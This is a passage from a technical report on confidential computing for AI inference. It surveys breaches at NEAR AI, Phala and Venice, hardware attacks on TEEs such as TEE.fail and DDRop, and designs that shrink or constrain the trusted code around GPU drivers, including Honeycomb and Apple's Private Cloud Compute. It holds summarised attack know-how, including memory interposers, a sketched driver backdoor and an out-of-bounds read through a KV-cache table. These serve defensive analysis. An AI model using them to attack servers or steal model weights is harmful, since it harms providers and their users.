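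This matters more in practice if an attacker can first steal a key from a TEE. Phala considered a related criticism, that dstack ties a connection key to the software's measurements and not to each session. Phala called this a design trade-off, because an attacker would have to extract the key from a production CVM. The operator could then withdraw approval from that version of the software. The NEAR AI incident weakens this defence, since an attacker did run code inside a production server. If the running software can read the key, such an attacker may be able to copy it and use it until users stop accepting the old measurements.

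Professional audits have covered only part of these systems. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* examined the libraries that set up attested connections, the program that handles keys and attestation requests inside the CVM, the disk-encryption tool, and the files used to build the image. The serving engine was outside its scope. According to Miller, this is the only professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI's and Phala's services, and no private inference provider known to Miller has a bug bounty programme that covers it.

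Volunteers do much of the remaining work, with mixed results. Miller describes a flaw in Venice's encryption that a researcher known as KTibow reported in November. Users encrypted their prompts, but the key for encrypting the answers travelled outside that encryption and through Venice's server. Anyone who controlled the server could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

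### Attacks on the TEE hardware

Some attacks would work even if the software inside the TEE had no flaws. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, in which the attacker puts a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot. The attacker must also control the OS kernel, as a dishonest cloud company already does on its own host. After about three minutes, the protections of Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's TEEs are no longer reliable. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use, while the Battering RAM and Wiretap attacks of a month earlier worked only on the older DDR4. A later attack, DDRop, also needs control of the server and a device on the memory connection. It feeds old encrypted data back to Intel's and AMD's processors, according to *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026).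 Other researchers have attacked Intel's TDX from the host with software alone, through side channels. A smaller operating system or driver would stop none of the physical attacks. Stopping those requires changes to the chips, or guards and locked cabinets.

### Why the public record is incomplete

The known cases are a skewed sample of attacks, because Dragos could detect a theft only if the thief used one of the planted secrets. The experiment would have missed a thief who quietly read medical notes or copied a model's weights. The three breached providers had not noticed the intrusions on their own, which suggests that other thefts have gone undetected.

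Disclosure has also been uneven, and OpenRouter says that some affected providers have not published an account. NEAR AI published one promptly, but it left out the proxy flaw and the missing password, which Miller reported. Those details were available because NEAR AI's code is public. Few outsiders could inspect NVIDIA's firmware or closed user-mode driver in the same way, so a short list of known flaws in them would be weak evidence that they are safe.

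Attackers also tend to stop at the first weakness that gets them what they want. Someone who can already read every prompt through the serving engine has no reason to use up a valuable flaw in the GPU driver. The lack of driver attacks on confidential inference may therefore mean only that attackers had easier routes.

### The failures by layer

The table sorts the cases by the layer that failed. An incident with several causes appears more than once.

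| Layer | Known failures | Would less trusted code have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Android zero-days; Quarkslab's two flaws; no known attack on confidential inference | Yes, by removing the flawed code or limiting what the driver can reach |
| OS kernel | None in these cases | Not tested |
| Serving engine | NEAR AI: a function that could run code | Yes, if the engine had left out that function |
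| Proxy and encryption code | NEAR AI: an outside request got through; Venice: a replaceable answer key | Perhaps, because shorter code is easier to review |
| Configuration | NEAR AI: no password; Phala: developer mode; WhatsApp: unmeasured settings | Partly, because fewer options leave fewer ways to make a mistake |
| Attestation checks | The six-system audit; diverted connections | Mostly no; the checks themselves have to improve |
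| Services outside the TEE | Phala: monitoring dashboard and management interface | No |
| TEE hardware | TEE.fail and DDRop | No |

Configuration contributed to both November incidents, and services outside the TEE contributed to both of Phala's incidents. An attestation policy that rejects development modes would have addressed some of these problems without removing any code, if it covered every machine that handles the prompt and someone enforced it. Customers who send plaintext prompts through a gateway depend on the gateway or the provider to enforce the policy.

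A smaller operating system would not have prevented any of the three attacks from starting. It might have limited the damage at NEAR AI, where the attacker moved from one inference server into the rest of the company. A guest with no administrative tools, no stored credentials and no permission to open outside connections would have made that move harder. But the builder can restrict Linux in the same ways, and the attacker could still have read the prompts on that server.

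Isolating the GPU driver would not have affected the three attacks either. It would guard against flaws like those Quarkslab found, and against a host that attacks the driver through shared memory. To protect the weights from an attacker like the one at NEAR AI, a design would also have to keep the serving engine from reading them. Moving the trust boundary into the accelerator could do that, but prompts would still be exposed if software on the CPU had to decrypt them.

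A small engine would have had the clearest effect, because it could have left out the function that NEAR AI's attacker used. Formal proofs could go further by ruling out whole kinds of behaviour, such as writing prompts to a log. Kang's group has built two systems with this aim. A formally verified engine would still not help users whose requests go to a server in developer mode.

Fixing the easier weaknesses would probably make driver flaws more useful to attackers. On Android, GPU drivers became a common target after the sandbox had blocked most other ways out of an app. If developers confine the serving engine so that taking it over no longer exposes the model weights, attackers who want the weights will have to look for a way past that confinement. The driver would be an obvious place to start, because the engine still has to send work to the GPU.

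## Running a smaller operating system around the driver

A developer can reduce the trusted code without NVIDIA's help by keeping the driver and shrinking the operating system around it. They can delete programs from the guest, compile a smaller Linux kernel or replace Linux. The more of the operating system a design changes, the harder it is to run NVIDIA's driver on it.

### Stripped guests for confidential containers

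Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, which normally share the host's OS kernel. The open-source project Kata Containers instead gives each pod its own small virtual machine, and confidential containers turn that machine into a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

To build the guest for NVIDIA GPUs, Kata Containers first assembles a complete Ubuntu system, compiles and signs NVIDIA's kernel modules, and installs NVIDIA's packages. It then copies only the necessary files into a new file system and leaves the rest of Ubuntu behind. The finished guest contains:

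- a Linux kernel and NVIDIA's kernel modules
- NVIDIA's user-mode libraries and tools
- NVRC, a small start-up program written in Rust
- the Kata agent, which starts and stops containers
- programs that handle attestation and fetch secrets
- BusyBox, a bundle of basic Unix commands

This guest runs on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including eight-GPU servers, and still contains the driver. According to Superuser, NVIDIA repeats its ordinary bare-metal GPU setup inside the Kata guest so that software behaves the same there as it does on bare metal.

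NVIDIA's design document, *Micro VM Guest Execution Environment for Confidential Containers*, describes how NVRC locks down the guest. NVRC loads the driver and then blocks any further kernel modules until the next restart, so an intruder with administrator rights can't load a vulnerable one. It also makes the main file system read-only, checks that every GPU is in confidential mode, and restarts the guest if one isn't. Each build signs its kernel modules with a new private key and then destroys that key.

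The document also proposes SELinux, which restricts what each program may access, and seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the OS kernel. It marks the stripped file system and module signing as done, but not SELinux or seccomp.

Some of the document's language overstates the result. It describes a "formally verified, minimal guest environment", but the verification covers the start-up program and other small Rust components, not the Linux kernel beneath them. For the strictest mode, it counts only the hardware TEE and the guest's OS kernel as trusted, which leaves out the serving engine and the GPU firmware, even though both can read the weights.

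### Why deleting programs is different from shrinking the OS kernel

Stripping the compiler and package manager from a guest makes it harder for an intruder who takes over the serving engine to explore the system and move on to other machines. But the engine can still call the same Linux functions and the same GPU driver. If one of those has a flaw, the developer has to compile Linux without the faulty feature or block the calls that reach it.

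A smaller file system doesn't always mean less code to trust. NVIDIA's design compresses the guest's programs, which makes the file system 30–50% smaller, but the programs unpack themselves when they start and the processor runs the same code as before.

The stripped guest runs any Linux container unchanged, so a container can also bring back software that the builders removed. Kata's own test example runs a small CUDA program in a container based on Ubuntu 22.04, which puts parts of Ubuntu back into the guest. A vLLM container adds Python, PyTorch and their dependencies. A developer who wants a small TCB therefore has to strip the container as well as the guest.

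### Withholding keys from the guest's administrator

The Kubernetes command kubectl exec lets an administrator run a program inside a container. In a confidential container, it could let the cloud company's staff into the protected area. NVIDIA uses a policy in the Kata agent to refuse commands that the workload's owner hasn't allowed.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, instead assume that the administrator gets in, and release the decryption keys only to the approved application. Their system adds a kernel module to the guest and works in four steps:

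1. The CVM starts, and the hardware's measurements cover the Linux kernel and the added module.
2. The module requests the GPU's attestation report. A key service, which runs in its own TEE, checks the reports from the CVM and GPU and gives the module a signing key.
3. The module measures the model server and signs the result.
4. The key service compares the measurement with the owner's policy and sends the keys to that application.

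The guest's Linux kernel also has its memory-dumping features switched off, so that an administrator can't use them to copy the application's memory.

EnclaveX limits who can get the keys, but it doesn't make the TCB smaller. Linux and the GPU driver stay in the guest, and the design adds the module, the key service and the SCONE software layer that the application runs in. Schambach and colleagues write that EnclaveX minimises the TCB, but they don't give its size. In their tests, SCONE relied on the CVM's memory encryption instead of adding its own. The guest's Linux kernel is therefore the barrier between the administrator and the application, and an administrator who could exploit a flaw in it might still read the weights.

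The researchers tested EnclaveX on an Intel server with TDX and one NVIDIA H200, running a Llama model with eight billion weights. EnclaveX was as fast as an ordinary CVM, because it does its work before inference starts. The CVM was much slower than an unprotected virtual machine, with 35–74% more delay between tokens and an 11–38% longer wait for the first token. The slowdowns were largest with small batches and short prompts, where GPU-CC's fixed delays matter most.

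Schambach and colleagues also report a throughput overhead of 35–63%. That range fits the measured delays only if they divided the lost throughput by the confidential setup's lower throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the loss would be about 26–39%.

Attesting the CVM and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds. These timings are useful, but the test did not show the complete chain of checks working. The server had a pre-production processor whose signature Intel's standard library couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped that step. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise.

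### Cutting Linux down to one program

Moon, Kim and colleagues, in *ASGARD* (2025), measured how much a guest shrinks when it keeps only what one model needs. They used the Rockchip RK3588S, a chip for Android devices that includes a small AI accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). They wanted to protect a company's model from the operating system of the device it runs on, without changing Rockchip's closed software.

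The model, Rockchip's drivers and a cut-down Linux run in a protected virtual machine. A small hypervisor keeps Android out of that machine's memory. It assigns the NPU to either Android or the virtual machine, one at a time, and resets the NPU at each handover so that no data stays behind.

The hypervisor had 12,000 lines of code, and the researchers added about 2,200. They avoided adding another 13,000 lines by leaving power and clock management to Android. This is safe on the RK3588S because the NPU shares its power supply with the unit that checks its memory accesses, so Android can't switch off the checks without switching off the NPU too.

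Moon and colleagues based the guest's kernel on a Linux kernel that Google had already optimised for size, and switched off 471 of its 915 options. They also made the model server the first program to run, so the guest needed almost no other programs.

| Part of the guest image | Before (MB) | After (MB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| NPU drivers and runtime | 5.894 | 5.894 |
| Rest of the Linux kernel | 17.249 | 7.652 |
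| C and C++ libraries | 4.015 | 3.870 |
| Utilities and model application | 0.854 | 0.023 |
| Total | 28.012 | 17.439 |

The image shrank by 38%, but the drivers and runtime stayed the same size, so their share grew from 21% to 34%. If the rest of the Linux kernel took up no space, 9.8 MB would remain, and 60% of that would be drivers and runtime.

About 3.3 MB of the remaining kernel comes from control-flow integrity, a set of checks that the compiler inserts to make it harder for an attacker to hijack a running program. Removing these checks would make the image smaller but less secure.

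Moon and colleagues switched off seccomp and SELinux, which NVIDIA proposes to add in its design. They argue that the guest's only program already has the model, so restricting that program would not protect the model further. That is reasonable for a guest that has no networking and receives small inputs through shared memory. But a language-model server has to parse strangers' prompts and keep network connections open, so restricting a compromised inference engine might stop it from sending the weights out.

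For the image-recognition model MobileNetV1, ASGARD took 2% longer than unprotected inference on the same NPU. The worst early result was a 34% slowdown, for a small text-generation model. The NPU interrupts the processor whenever it reaches an operation it can't perform, and each interrupt has to pass through Android before it reaches the guest. Regrouping those operations so that one interrupt could serve several of them cut exits from the guest from 38 to 20, and the slowdown to 3%. Across all six models, the final results ranged from 1% faster than unprotected inference to 6% slower.

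ASGARD protects against attackers who control Android, but not against those who can probe the device's memory, which it doesn't encrypt. Its guest had only 512 MB of memory, so the speed results are weak evidence of how a model split across eight GPUs would perform. The finding about size is more likely to apply there, because a vendor's closed driver will make up a growing share of any guest as the rest of its code shrinks.

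### Apple's control of chip, driver and operating system

Apple can remove more of the trusted code than NVIDIA's customers can, because it designs its own chips and writes the GPU driver and operating system for them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers the company introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers use Apple chips instead of data-centre GPUs and run "a hardened subset of the foundations of iOS and macOS".

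Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only measurements and log entries that Apple defined in advance can leave the server. The chip's security processor loads a list of approved programs, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. A separate process handles each request first, so a flaw in that code does not directly expose the process that runs the model. The server loses the encryption keys for its data storage at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

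These measures protect users' prompts from Apple's own staff. They don't show whether weights can be hidden from a server's operator, because Apple operates the servers and controls the models on them. Apple doesn't say how much code its system contains, so outsiders can't compare its size with that of Linux and NVIDIA's driver.

The system has grown since its launch. Apple's security guide for the service now covers multi-turn agents, image generation, speech synthesis and the analysis of home-camera video, according to a table of contents captured by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. Each feature adds code, though Apple isolates some of it. One component, for example, does nothing but decode untrusted images and video.

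Apple publishes the compiled software for every release but only part of the source code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match. They found an apparent mismatch. A device uses digital tokens to prove that it may use the service, and the published source code checks the signature on one of them. When the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, Apple's servers still accepted the token. The gap did not expose anyone's prompts, and a request still needed a second, valid token. But an auditor who read only the source would have wrongly concluded that the servers checked the signature.

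*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that a program with Apple's approval could use the prompts it legitimately sees to train a model. Matching source code would not be enough to rule that out, because reviewers would also have to examine the model files, the settings and everything the server sends out.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers handle its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says they combine Intel processors in TDX mode with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple still approves all the software on these servers but did not design their chips.

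Apple counts everything on these servers as trusted, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the guest and its applications. Most CVM designs exclude the host from the trusted code, but Apple does not want to rely on the TEE alone to stop attacks from the host, including side channels. Apple and Google therefore built an open-source host stack that researchers can inspect.

Apple doesn't name the GPU driver in the guest, but it is presumably NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA's confidential computing product requires it. If so, Apple now depends on NVIDIA's driver for its hardest tasks, even though it had built its own chip, driver and operating system for private inference.

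### Dividing the guest with a microkernel

A microkernel such as seL4 keeps only basic jobs like scheduling, memory management and message passing in the privileged part of the system. Everything else runs as separate programs. Each program can use only the memory and devices for which it holds a capability, a permission it cannot forge.

In 2025, Weidinger, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, proposed building CVMs this way, with seL4 as the microkernel. One service in the guest would handle attestation, another would handle communication, and the applications would run beside them. If an attacker took over the communication service, seL4 would still stop it from reading an application's memory.

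The Fraunhofer prototype runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. A CVM sometimes needs the host's help with an instruction, such as a query about the processor's features, but the host must not see the rest of the guest's state. The processor therefore interrupts the guest first. Code that the team added to seL4 then copies only the necessary values into a shared page for the host to act on, and checks the result before using it. The team also changed how seL4 sets up its page tables to mark which memory the processor should encrypt.

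With these changes, seL4 could run a "Hello World" program in a CVM. The team still planned to add attestation and formally verified drivers for virtual disks and network cards. seL4's existing proofs cover particular versions of its code, so someone would also have to extend them to cover the changes. The uses Weidinger suggests, such as storing keys or running a VPN gateway, don't need a GPU.

To serve a large model on seL4, a developer would have to port NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver or keep a copy of Linux in the guest to run it. Either way, the driver could read the weights. seL4 would most clearly help protect secrets that the driver never needs. For example, a small service could hold the guest's private key, so that an attacker who took over the driver couldn't copy the key and decrypt other prompts. Apple does something similar in Google's data centres, where a separate CVM with no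 outside inputs holds such keys.

### Rust kernels and unikernels

Asterinas is an OS kernel written in Rust that aims to run Linux programs unchanged. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that C allows, and Asterinas confines the code that bypasses Rust's checks to a small core. But Asterinas reproduces only Linux's system calls, and NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver depends on functions inside the Linux kernel, so someone would have to port the driver. Unless they also rewrote it, the guest would contain hundreds of thousands of lines of C with access to the GPU.

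A unikernel is smaller still. It combines one application with only the operating-system functions that application needs, and runs as a single program in a virtual machine. Unikernels are usually too small to include a GPU driver. Cricket, a research system from RWTH Aachen University, lets them use a GPU by intercepting the application's CUDA calls and sending them to another machine that has one.

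The unikernel can then be tiny, but the weights have to reach the machine with the GPU, which still runs Linux and NVIDIA's driver. Both machines belong to the TCB for the weights, along with the software that forwards the calls. This arrangement could help protect a secret that stays in the unikernel, such as a signing key, but it doesn't reduce the amount of code that can read the weights.

### How much a smaller OS kernel can save

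The earlier count for one NVIDIA server was 3.23 million lines, covering the core of Linux, NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, PyTorch and vLLM. The next table shows how that total changes if the driver stays. It assumes the small engine is the 5,000-line Mini-SGLang and the new OS kernel has 50,000 lines, several times as many as the original verified version of seL4.

| Change | Lines left | Reduction |
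|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,230,106 | – |
| Small engine instead of vLLM | 2,705,569 | 16.2% |
| Small OS kernel instead of Linux | 2,435,113 | 24.6% |
| No OS kernel at all | 2,385,113 | 26.2% |
| Small engine and small OS kernel | 1,910,576 | 40.9% |

Replacing Linux removes about a quarter of the code. Making the new OS kernel even smaller hardly helps, because removing all its code would save only another 1.6 percentage points.

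The reduction is larger if the count includes only the operating system and GPU software. In Mai and colleagues' count for an AMD card, removing Linux entirely would cut the total by 44.5% and leave more than a million lines of GPU software.

Counting whole source trees makes the change look much larger. Replacing all 32.4 million lines of Linux with 50,000 would cut the total line count by 92%, but a developer can get most of that reduction from an ordinary Linux build that leaves out unused hardware support.

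These estimates favour the small OS kernel because they leave out the code that would have to replace the Linux functions that NVIDIA's driver calls, and the separate programs for disks and networking. They also treat every line as equally dangerous, although a microkernel could reduce the harm from a flawed driver by running it as a separate process with fewer privileges.

With both the small engine and the small OS kernel, NVIDIA's driver would make up 49% of the remaining lines, up from 29%. Nearly all the rest would be PyTorch.

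## Keeping the driver but taking away its power over the weights

Several designs keep the driver and try to limit what it can do, but they protect different things from different attackers. Stopping a faulty driver from taking over the OS kernel does not stop it from reading the weights, because managing GPU memory already gives the driver access to them.

gVisor's sandbox, described in *GPU Support*, filters the calls that an application can make to the driver. Metzger and colleagues at Cambridge moved a GPU driver out of the OS kernel. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) added checks to GPU kernels so that several customers could share a GPU. Mai and colleagues went furthest with Honeycomb, which surrounds an untrusted driver with small programs that check its actions.

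| Design | What it protects | From what | Can the driver still read the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor's nvproxy | The host's OS kernel | A malicious or hijacked application | Yes |
| Cambridge driver | The OS kernel, and memory that no GPU program uses | A flawed or malicious GPU driver | Yes |
| Guardian | Each application's GPU memory | Other applications on the same GPU | Yes |
| Honeycomb | Each application's GPU data | The driver, the host and other applications | No, if the checks work as designed |

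### Filtering calls to the driver

gVisor is an open-source sandbox for containers. It handles most of an application's requests to the OS kernel in a separate process, called the sentry, which can make only a limited set of requests to the real OS kernel. A program that uses a GPU still needs the real driver, so gVisor has a component called nvproxy that passes requests through to it.

An application uses these requests, called ioctls, to reserve GPU memory or set up a channel, for example. nvproxy copies each request's parameters, translates any memory addresses or file handles in them, and forwards the request. It doesn't reproduce the driver's own logic, so it adds little delay.

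gVisor's developers decided which requests to allow by running a large number of GPU programs and recording which requests they made. A filter in the OS kernel blocks all other requests, even if an attacker takes over the sentry. By default, nvproxy also leaves out the driver's graphics and video features.

The list needs regular maintenance because NVIDIA can change the layout of these requests in any release. gVisor keeps separate rules for each driver version it supports and normally won't run with any other, so an operator who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait until gVisor supports the fixed version.

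The filter blocks attacks on driver features that nvproxy doesn't support, but it doesn't stop an attack that exploits a flaw in how the driver handles a permitted request. The gVisor project acknowledges that gVisor is "much less effective" against flaws in NVIDIA's driver than against other flaws in the OS kernel. gVisor also doesn't check the memory buffers that a request tells the GPU to use.

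A developer could run the serving engine in a gVisor sandbox inside a CVM. This would make it harder for an attacker who took over the engine to take over the guest's OS kernel. But the engine's process already has the weights, and it can make the GPU copy them without making an ioctl. The driver would be as trusted as before, and the TCB would also include gVisor's sentry, which handles the engine's files and network traffic.

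### Running the driver as an ordinary process

Metzger and colleagues consider a different threat, an attacker who uses the GPU driver to gain the OS kernel's privileges. The attacker might exploit a bug in the driver or insert malicious code before the vendor ships it. They sketch, for example, a two-line backdoor that gives administrator rights to any program sending the driver a secret combination of parameters.

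They run the driver as an ordinary process, which cannot change such records in the OS kernel. They moved Panfrost, an open driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, out of the kernel of CheriBSD, a research version of the FreeBSD operating system. Three jobs needed special treatment.

Interrupts need a quick response, and waking the separate driver process takes too long. A small eBPF program in the OS kernel therefore acknowledges each interrupt, and the driver process does the rest later. eBPF is a restricted language whose programs run in a sandbox.

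Page tables were the greatest danger, because a driver that controlled them could expose any part of the computer's memory to the GPU. The researchers gave the job of managing the page tables to a separate 822-line component, which stays in the OS kernel and is supposed to be vetted by the operating system's maker. It creates entries only for memory already set aside for GPU buffers.

The driver also needs the GPU's control registers, some of which set the location of the page tables. The driver process can access the other registers directly but has to go through the vetted component for anything that involves page tables.

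For a driver this small, the change increased the amount of privileged code. Panfrost had 3,209 lines in the OS kernel, while the new design has 4,511, made up of the 822-line component, a 1,020-line eBPF interpreter and a 2,669-line general framework. The benefit comes with larger drivers, since all GPU drivers could share the framework and the interpreter. Replacing the 935,000 lines of NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver with even 50,000 lines of privileged code would be a large reduction.

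The second version of the design uses CHERI, a set of processor extensions that turn pointers into capabilities. An ordinary pointer is only a number, so a faulty program can change it to point anywhere. A capability also records the start and end of the memory it covers and what the program may do there. The processor blocks any access outside those limits, which a program can narrow but never widen.

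With CHERI, the driver and applications can share one address space without being able to read each other's memory, so the processor doesn't have to switch page tables each time an application calls the driver. CHERI can also protect individual registers, whereas ordinary memory protection works on whole pages, which may contain both safe and dangerous registers.

Neither version protects the weights from the driver. The driver process still creates GPU buffers and submits GPU kernels for every application, and each application gives the driver a handle to its own GPU session. A malicious driver could apparently use that handle to open the buffer that holds the weights or submit a GPU kernel that copies them. Metzger and colleagues don't claim to prevent this.

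The design could still make stolen weights harder to send out, because an administrator can deny an ordinary process access to the network and files. In a CVM, however, the driver must communicate with the GPU through memory it shares with the host. A malicious driver could write the weights there in plaintext for a dishonest cloud company to collect.

### Measured costs on a small Arm GPU

The researchers tested the design on Arm's Morello, a prototype processor and the only CHERI system with a working GPU. The GPU is a Mali G76, a mobile model that shares main memory with the processor. They ported 14 GPU-compute programs by hand and ran a set of graphics tests. The table gives the increase in running time over the original driver.

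| Test | Ordinary process | CHERI version |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPU compute, mean | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| GPU compute, worst case | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics, mean | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Graphics, worst case | 12.6% | 11.2% |

A simplified version of their formula explains the wide range:

running time ≈ *s* × (*d* + *e*) + *c*

Here *s* is the number of times the program submits a GPU kernel, *d* is the original driver's time per submission, *e* is the extra time per submission in the new design, and *c* is the time for computing and copying data. If *e* were 50 microseconds, a program with 1,000 submissions would take 50 milliseconds longer. That would add 10% to the running time of a half-second program and 1% to that of a five-second one.

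The two programs with overheads above 20% submit many short GPU kernels and wait for each to finish. Other programs can prepare the next submission while the GPU is still working, which hides much of the delay.

The averages are probably high for GPU computing in general, because Metzger and colleagues mostly chose programs that submit work often. They also used only one processor core. More cores would have given their driver an unfair advantage, since it is split into several threads and the original isn't.

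The CHERI figures depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Programs that share an address space could use the processor's branch predictor, which guesses what code will run next, to attack each other. Morello normally prevents this by clearing the predictor when it switches address spaces. The researchers propose a new register that would make sharing safe without clearing the predictor. They couldn't add the register to the chip, so they imitated its expected overhead in the tests.

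### From Mali to data-centre GPUs

Metzger and colleagues expect the approach to work on larger GPUs, because those also have page tables, interrupts, control registers and ways to submit work. The version without CHERI could run on ordinary processors.

For inference, the percentage overhead might be even lower. On Morello, each submission goes from the application to the driver process, then to a scheduler in the OS kernel and back. On an NVIDIA GPU with GPU-CC off, the serving engine submits work directly to the GPU, so moving the kernel-mode driver into a process should barely affect the time per token. It would mainly slow start-up, memory reservation and fault handling. With GPU-CC on, the overhead would depend on whether launches involve the kernel-mode driver, which researchers have not settled.

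Separating the page tables would be harder on NVIDIA's GPUs than on the Mali GPU, where withholding a few registers at the end of the register window was enough. NVIDIA's unified-memory driver changes page tables by sending commands to a copy engine, so the vetted component would have to control those commands as well.

It is also unclear which NVIDIA registers are safe to hand over. The Cambridge team had a similar problem with the Mali GPU, for which they had only a list of register names that other developers had worked out. They point out that early NVIDIA GPUs had several indirect routes to registers and video memory, any of which could bypass a restriction on the direct route. NVIDIA could separate the safe registers from the unsafe ones much more reliably than anyone else.

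Even a perfect division would leave the driver with the session keys of GPU-CC, and so with a way to read the weights.

### Honeycomb's two monitors

Honeycomb, by Mai and colleagues, assumes that an attacker can control the operating system, the hypervisor, the GPU driver and the compiler, and can tap the link between the processor and the GPU. It excludes side channels and attacks on the GPU's own memory. Its aim is to let applications that don't trust one another share a GPU.

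The driver and the application run in separate virtual machines. Each machine has a security monitor, a small privileged program that checks what the larger software does. The application's monitor runs inside its confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest Linux. The driver's monitor is a hypervisor that runs beneath the driver's Linux.

Running a GPU kernel takes four steps:

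1. The application asks to load a file of compiled GPU kernels, and its monitor intercepts the request.
2. A program called the validator examines the machine code. If the code passes, the monitor copies it to GPU memory that the application cannot change and records the conditions that the kernel's inputs must meet.
3. When the application launches the kernel, the monitor checks the inputs against those conditions. It then adds the launch to the GPU's queue, which the application cannot write to.
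4. The driver's monitor intercepts all the driver's accesses to GPU registers and page tables. It keeps a record of who owns each page of GPU memory and blocks the driver from giving one application's page to another.

Data sits unencrypted in GPU memory, but the application's monitor encrypts everything that crosses to or from the GPU. A trusted GPU kernel does the same on the GPU. The driver helps set up the transfers but doesn't get the key.

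The driver's monitor also has to recognise a correct start-up sequence, for which AMD has no public specification. Mai and colleagues recorded a normal start-up on an RX 6900 XT and used the driver's source code to work out which steps may follow one another. In the process they found five bugs in AMD's driver, which, for example, enabled two queues before setting all their parameters. AMD's developers confirmed all five bugs, and Linux has included the fixes since version 5.19.

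This protects an application's GPU data from the driver, but not from the application itself. An attacker who took over the serving engine could still ask for the weights back, and the monitor would treat the request as legitimate.

### Checking GPU kernels before they run

The validator protects the monitors and the other applications from malicious GPU kernels. Honeycomb divides each application's GPU address space into four regions:

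| Region | Typical contents | What the application's GPU kernels can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Honeycomb's keys and outgoing messages | Nothing |
| Read-only | Launch inputs and incoming messages | Read |
| Read-write | Register values set aside during a computation | Save and reload those values |
| Private | The application's own data, such as weights | Read and write |

Before a GPU kernel runs, the validator tries to prove that each of the kernel's memory accesses stays in a permitted region. It also checks that the kernel never reads an uninitialised register and that every jump leads to a valid instruction. The validator reads the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

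Mai and colleagues illustrate a successful proof with a GPU kernel that fills an array. It has 128 groups of 256 threads, or 32,768 threads in all, numbered from 0 to 32,767. Thread *i* writes four bytes at this address:

start of array + 4 × *i*

The last thread therefore finishes writing 131,072 bytes after the start of the array. If the array begins at least that far before the end of the private region, every write is safe. The validator turns this into a condition that the monitor checks once per launch, so the 32,768 threads do no extra work.

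Matrix multiplication follows a similar pattern, because each address depends on a row number, a column number and the matrix size. The validator handles such cases with standard methods from compiler research. Mai and colleagues avoided a general theorem prover because Z3, a common one, would have added about 525,000 lines to the trusted code.

A paged KV cache doesn't fit this pattern. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and can put a conversation's blocks anywhere in the cache. A table records where each block went. To read token 37, counting from zero, the GPU kernel does the following:

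1. It divides 37 by 16, which gives block 2 of the conversation and position 5 within that block.
2. It looks up entry 2 in the conversation's table and finds, for example, the number 803.
3. It reads position 5 in block 803 of the cache.

The validator can show that the second step stays inside the table. But it cannot verify in advance that the table contains 803, because other software writes that number while the server is running. If the entry were 50 million instead, the third step could read far outside the private region.

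The developer has to add a check to the GPU kernel between the second and third steps. If the cache has 10,000 blocks, the kernel must confirm that the number is between 0 and 9,999. Programmers write this kind of access as `a[b[i]]`, where one array supplies the position in another.

### Honeycomb's trusted code and the Linux it leaves out

Mai and colleagues give the following count for Honeycomb:

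| Part of Honeycomb | Lines |
|---|---:|
| Application's monitor | 9,839 |
| Driver's monitor and virtual machine support | 9,376 |
| Validator | 12,299 |
| Rust runtime | 50,864 |
| Published total | 82,738 |

The parts add up to 82,378 lines, so the published total probably has two digits swapped. Most of the code is Rust's own support library, and only about 31,500 lines are specific to Honeycomb. Honeycomb's 18-fold reduction is relative to Linux and AMD's kernel-mode driver.

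The count treats the application's guest Linux as untrusted, but the published design doesn't explain how it hides the application's ordinary memory from Linux. AMD's processors give a CVM four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, which are separate from the usual division between an OS kernel and its programs. Honeycomb's monitor runs at level 0, while the guest Linux and the application both run at level 1. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that a guest's OS kernel can access all the guest's memory unless these levels restrict it. They can't keep Linux out of the application's memory here because both run at the same level.

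Weights pass through the application's memory on their way to the GPU, so a hijacked guest Linux could copy them from there. It could also read any text or results that the application keeps in CPU memory. Honeycomb's monitor checks the application's interactions with the GPU, but Linux could steal the data without using the GPU.

If the guest Linux belongs in the TCB, Honeycomb reduces the TCB much less. Adding the 844,993 lines of core Linux brings Honeycomb's total to about 928,000 lines. This is only 1.6 times smaller than Linux and the kernel-mode driver combined, or 2 times smaller if the comparison also includes AMD's user-side software.

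A developer could recover most of the saving by replacing Linux in the application's guest with a smaller kernel. The GPU driver is in another virtual machine, so the guest's operating system doesn't need to be able to run it. With a 50,000-line kernel, the total would be about 133,000 lines, or about one-eleventh the size of Linux and the kernel-mode driver combined. Replacing Linux would be more useful here than in an ordinary CVM, where the driver would remain in the same guest.

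Alternatively, the monitor could put the application and Linux on different privilege levels. *The Road to Trust* (2024), a paper on building enclaves inside CVMs, describes how each page of memory can have different permissions at each level. Software at a higher level can take away a lower level's access to a page. But every switch between levels has to go through the hypervisor, which would slow an application that often calls Linux.

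Mai and colleagues also had not yet turned on memory encryption for the prototype's driver virtual machine, because it complicated giving that machine direct access to the GPU. A hostile host could therefore have tampered with the driver's monitor. The design also needs a protected link to the GPU, such as SEV-TIO, AMD's version of the direct-access method that would replace bounce buffers.

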